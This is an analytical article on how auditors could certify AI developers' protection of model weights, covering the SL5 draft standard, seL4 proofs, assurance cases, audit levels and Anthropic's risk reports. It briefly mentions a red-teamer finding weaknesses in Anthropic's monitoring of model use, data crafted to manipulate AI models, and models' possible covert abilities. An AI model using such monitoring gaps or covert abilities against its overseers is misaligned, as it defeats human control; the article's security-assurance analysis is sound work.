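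Auditors already sign claims about controls. In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which business customers often request from software companies, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic wrote in February that it had tried to align its protection of model weights broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and two international standards.

Auditors often check only a sample of records, which is not enough for model weights. Suppose staff opened the weights 10,000 times, and the auditor picks 59 of those occasions at random and finds two approvals for each. The auditor can then be 95 percent confident that no more than about 500 of the 10,000 occasions (5 percent) lacked a second approval, but a thief needs only one such occasion. The auditor would do better to check all 10,000 records with software and then try to open the weights without approval.

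A test claim reports what happened in a test, so it can be true even if the test was weak. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the report of that name, mentions a small example. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring how its own staff use its models, and found several new weaknesses. Had the researcher found none, an assessor could have signed a statement that the system withstood one skilled person for three weeks. Readers would still have had to judge how likely that person was to find a weakness.

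Regulators and customers mostly want a resistance claim. To make one, the assessor has to extend a test result from one team to a whole class of attackers, and from a few past weeks to a future date. More tests of the same kind will not justify this for top-tier attackers, so the assessor needs reasons based on the system's design.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, has published part of such a design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the world's most capable institutions. The draft is based on SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It reprints the catalogue's text for each control selected and adds any further SL5 requirements.

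This first version covers parts of ten families of controls, from access and personnel to supply chains. It includes only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

In this design, all work on the most sensitive models takes place on a network with no outside connections. The systems on that network that directly handle the weights are kept in "Weight Enclaves", each inside a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers must use encrypted drives. The rooms follow US intelligence rules for secure facilities, with shielding against radio signals and no wireless devices. At least two fully vetted people must be present at all times.

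Several of the requirements are specific enough for an assessor to check. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the developer must test whether a sample of them keep the host computer out of their memory, prove their identity correctly and reject unsigned firmware. The encryption devices that link sites need validation under a US government standard, and each link needs two devices from different suppliers. The developer must also test whether data can get out of the enclaves, though under the draft the developer decides how often.

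These checks are good evidence for a controls claim, but they cannot support a resistance claim at SL5, partly for reasons that Thiergart and colleagues give. Their draft requires developers to screen incoming data for content designed to manipulate AI models, but they add that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance network links against a leading state. A developer could therefore meet every requirement in the draft and still have these weaknesses.

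The draft is more useful where it states what a control depends on. Thiergart and colleagues say that the limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and that developers otherwise need other controls. An assessor can measure the size of both the model and the outputs.

### What a proof covers

For some components, a developer can go further and prove that the design works. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that manages memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification says. They later proved that it isolates programs, so one cannot read or change another's data without permission. The proof covers every possible input, including any that an attacker years ahead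 of the public might try, which testing cannot do.

In a test for DARPA, the US military's research agency, a red team started inside one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer, which ran seL4, and tried to break out. After six weeks, the team had not succeeded.

But the proof depends on assumptions about the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in the design of most fast processors. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can steer the guesses so that the processor reads secret data without the kernel's permission, then work out the data by timing later memory accesses. seL4's isolation proof explicitly excluded timing leaks, so it remained correct, but programs on affected processors were no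 longer safely isolated.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, proving a million lines of code would take about 2,300 person-years. AI may greatly reduce that work, but a proof of the same kernel would still depend on the same assumptions about the processor.

Developers can reduce both the cost and the number of assumptions by shrinking the trusted core, the parts that must work correctly for the weights to stay secret. In the SL5 design, the AI chip decrypts the weights, uses them and encrypts whatever leaves it. An attacker who controlled the host computer would see only encrypted data, so an assessor could argue that the weights stay secret without relying on the host's operating system, which has millions of lines of code.

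Current chips do not fully achieve this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected part of the main processor to isolate their memory, and that commercial manufacturers do not aim to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also get the weights out by combining operations that the chip allows individually. The research design Ascend-CC addresses both the dependence on the main processor and the combining of operations, but chipmakers need years to add such features to a product.

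Dedicated hardware for one task could be simpler still. A device that only counts the bytes leaving the enclave and blocks any beyond a limit does not have to run anyone else's programs, so it is much less exposed to attacks like Spectre. Engineers might be able to prove its whole design correct, but the assessor would still have to trust the factory that made it.

### Writing the assumptions down

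An assurance case is a written argument that connects a security claim to its evidence and states its assumptions. For example, a developer might claim that nobody can copy a four-terabyte model over the network within two years. The argument could be that all outgoing data passes through one limiter, that the limiter allows 10 gigabytes a year, and that a usable copy takes up more than 20 gigabytes. The evidence would be network plans, tests of the limiter and research on compression. A critic then has to say which step is wrong. If somebody compressed the model to 20 gigabytes, readers could see that the argument had failed and why.

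If the reasoning is sound, a theft can happen only when at least one assumption is false. This gives an upper limit on the risk:

P(theft) ≤ P(assumption 1 is false) + P(assumption 2 is false) + …

If each of ten assumptions has a 1 percent chance of being false, the risk of theft is at most 10 percent, whether or not the assumptions are independent. That would be enough for the informal reading of SL5. Relying on a list of assumptions is probably the best way to make a resistance claim, because the assessor would only need to judge a few statements about the system instead of imagining every attack.

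The assessor still has to estimate a probability for each statement. seL4's developers had said that their proof didn't cover timing leaks, but nobody could tell from that how likely a flaw as serious as Spectre was. Assumptions about staff and chip factories are at least as hard to quantify. An assumption can also be missing from the argument because nobody thought of it, and the sum then understates the risk.

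Anthropic's August risk report has a similar structure, though it addresses a different danger, that Anthropic's own models might cause serious harm through misalignment. It sets out eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims depend on one, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Readers therefore know which claim to check first. He also objected that Anthropic argued against eight specific ways the harm might come about, which gives little assurance about a ninth. The same objection applies to an assurance case for weights that deals with RAND's 38 attack vectors one by one.

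People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed, and this affects what they look for. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that its safety case, the equivalent document for safety, was full of errors, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI developer's assurance case would need a reviewer whose job is to find and attack its weakest assumption.

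### How sure the auditor is

A certificate should also state how closely the auditor looked. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-3 they take less on trust, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

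RAND's security levels (SLs) describe how strong the defences are, whereas the AALs describe how much confidence an audit deserves. An AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is only at SL2. A reader who sees "level 4" on a certificate needs to know which scale it refers to.

Even the highest AAL would leave much of the problem with top-tier attackers unsolved. Ruling out deception helps when the developer knows about a weakness and hides it. But a developer that doesn't know about a zero-day in its systems or a spy on its staff can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. Deception matters more when certifying resistance to weaker attackers, because the developer usually knows whether it has installed updates and who can access the weights.

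### Officials who accept the remaining risk

Governments have to put classified systems into service without proof that they are secure. In the US, an assessor examines the system's controls and reports any weaknesses. A senior official then reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and the schedule for repairs, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If so, the official signs an authorisation to operate, often with conditions and an end date. The signature means that a named person knows about certain risks and has decided that the work justifies them, but it does not guarantee that attackers will fail.

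This has an advantage over a resistance claim because the official does not have to pretend to know p. The official may also have secret intelligence, which a private auditor would lack, about who wants the weights and how they operate. But officials can only weigh risks that someone has told them about. An AI model reportedly found flaws in classified systems within hours, which suggests that approval can leave many flaws undiscovered.

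The arrangement also depends on who signs. A government official accepts the risk on behalf of the government whose secrets are at stake. In the SL5 draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager approves the secure facilities. They know the site better than any outsider, but their employer profits when the work goes ahead, and much of the harm from stolen weights could fall on people outside the company. A government official who could refuse approval would represent those outsiders better. Thiergart and colleagues note that developers may need government involvement anyway, at least to vet staff properly.

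### What Anthropic claims and leaves out

Anthropic's risk reports contain an example of a limited claim. In February Anthropic said it aimed to protect the weights of its more capable models against most attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

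Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A junior engineer who could ask for an hour's access to repair a fault would count as sophisticated, regardless of skill. The claim therefore covers only insiders who have no authorised way to reach these systems, although many readers would probably assume it covers everyone except trained spies.

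*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept much the same scope and said that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel chains of zero-days. It listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, a second person's approval for access to the weights, and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. If the second-approval rule has a caveat, it could be a harmless exception for emergencies or an account that can bypass the rule altogether.

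Anthropic has a good reason to keep the exceptions secret, since a list of them would help attackers. But an auditor could read them in confidence and sign a public statement on whether any of them defeats the control it applies to.

Nobody has published such a statement about Anthropic's weights. METR (2026) did review the February report's section on automated research, and specified which section and version of the text its opinion covered. thezvi noted that the trust with the power to request an outside review of the August report had not done so.

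Anthropic names the attackers it does not claim to stop, which gives readers more information than a general assurance of "industry-leading security" would. But a developer that sets its own scope can also narrow it. In May 2025, days before Anthropic first applied this level of protection to a model, it changed its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. If an outside body defined the classes of attacker, as RAND has done, such a change would at least be visible, because the developer would have to ask for a lower grade.

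### Expiry dates and reassessment

A certificate describes a system as it was when assessed, but the system keeps changing. Suppose that each week's changes at a developer have a 2 percent chance of opening a new route to the weights. The assessor could leave the certificate in force until it expires, or could require a review after certain kinds of change. The table shows the chance that no new route is open under each option, assuming that reviews immediately catch and fix 80 percent of harmful changes. The figures are illustrative.

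| Time since the assessment | No reviews | Reviews after major changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 92% | 98% |
| 26 weeks | 59% | 90% |
| 52 weeks | 35% | 81% |
| 104 weeks | 12% | 66% |

An assessor who wants at least a 90 percent chance that the finding still holds would have to set the certificate to expire after about five weeks without reviews, but could allow half a year with them. For model weights, good reasons for a review would include a new data centre, a new supplier that can install updates, or a change in who can approve access.

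Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management periodically, review major releases and serious incidents when they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automated monitoring. METR's review included a small version of this: METR promised a further update if Anthropic changed the public text in ways that affected METR's opinion.

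An assessor also has to specify which version of a policy a certificate refers to. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. According to the policy's web page, three new versions took effect within ten weeks between April and July 2026. An assessor who certified only that Anthropic followed "its policy" would have left readers unsure what the company had promised.

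Some events that should end a certificate happen outside the developer's organization. When researchers published Spectre, every claim that relied on affected processors to isolate programs had to be reassessed, even at companies that had changed nothing. A large improvement in publicly available AI would also be a reason to reassess. But a state that finds a new zero-day will not announce it, so no review will follow. A certificate that covers top-tier attackers therefore needs an expiry date that allows for changes defenders cannot see.

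Expiry dates do not help if the statement was wrong from the start. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated answers from Anthropic's models used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic's February report rated the risk in this area as very low while the filters were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later raised its rating for February to low and explained that it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, so automated monitoring of those records could not have raised an alarm.

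Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. Under a certification scheme, corrections should not depend on the developer's goodwill. Assessors would need a duty to correct or withdraw a certificate that turns out to have been wrong, and to tell everyone who relied on it.

### Will readers notice the limits?

Critics can object that the people who use the certificate will overlook its limits. Buyers will see only that a developer "passed", and lawmakers will name the certificate in a statute without its exclusions. A developer with a controls claim could then advertise itself as secure against states, or cite the certificate in court after a theft. On this view, a narrow certificate is worse than none because it gives people confidence they would not otherwise have.

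The description of SL5 has lost qualifications as it has been restated. The SL5 draft kept "plausibly" from RAND's cautious wording but dropped "claimed" and "most". The Institute for Security and Technology's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* drops every qualification, describing SL5 as security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". Specialists wrote that page, and a procurement officer or a journalist is unlikely to be more careful.

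But people will have to make decisions about these companies whether or not certificates exist. If assessors refuse to sign anything, buyers and lawmakers will have only the developers' word, leaks, and newspaper reports, such as those that led to the dispute in December 2026. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot solve this, because many of the details should stay confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. An auditor who can inspect Anthropic's six withheld caveats knows something outsiders cannot find out, and it would be a waste not to let the auditor report it.

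The objection is strongest against certificates that carry a security level in their name. A grade such as "SL5 certified" sounds like a claim of resistance even if the assessor only checked a list of controls. Regulators could forbid such names unless the certificate does claim resistance, and write laws that require a specific statement instead of a grade. They could also require developers to state the main exclusion wherever they quote the result. An advertisement would then have to read something like: "An independent auditor confirmed that two people approved every recorded access to our model weights from January to June 2027. The auditor did not assess whether a foreign state could steal the weights."
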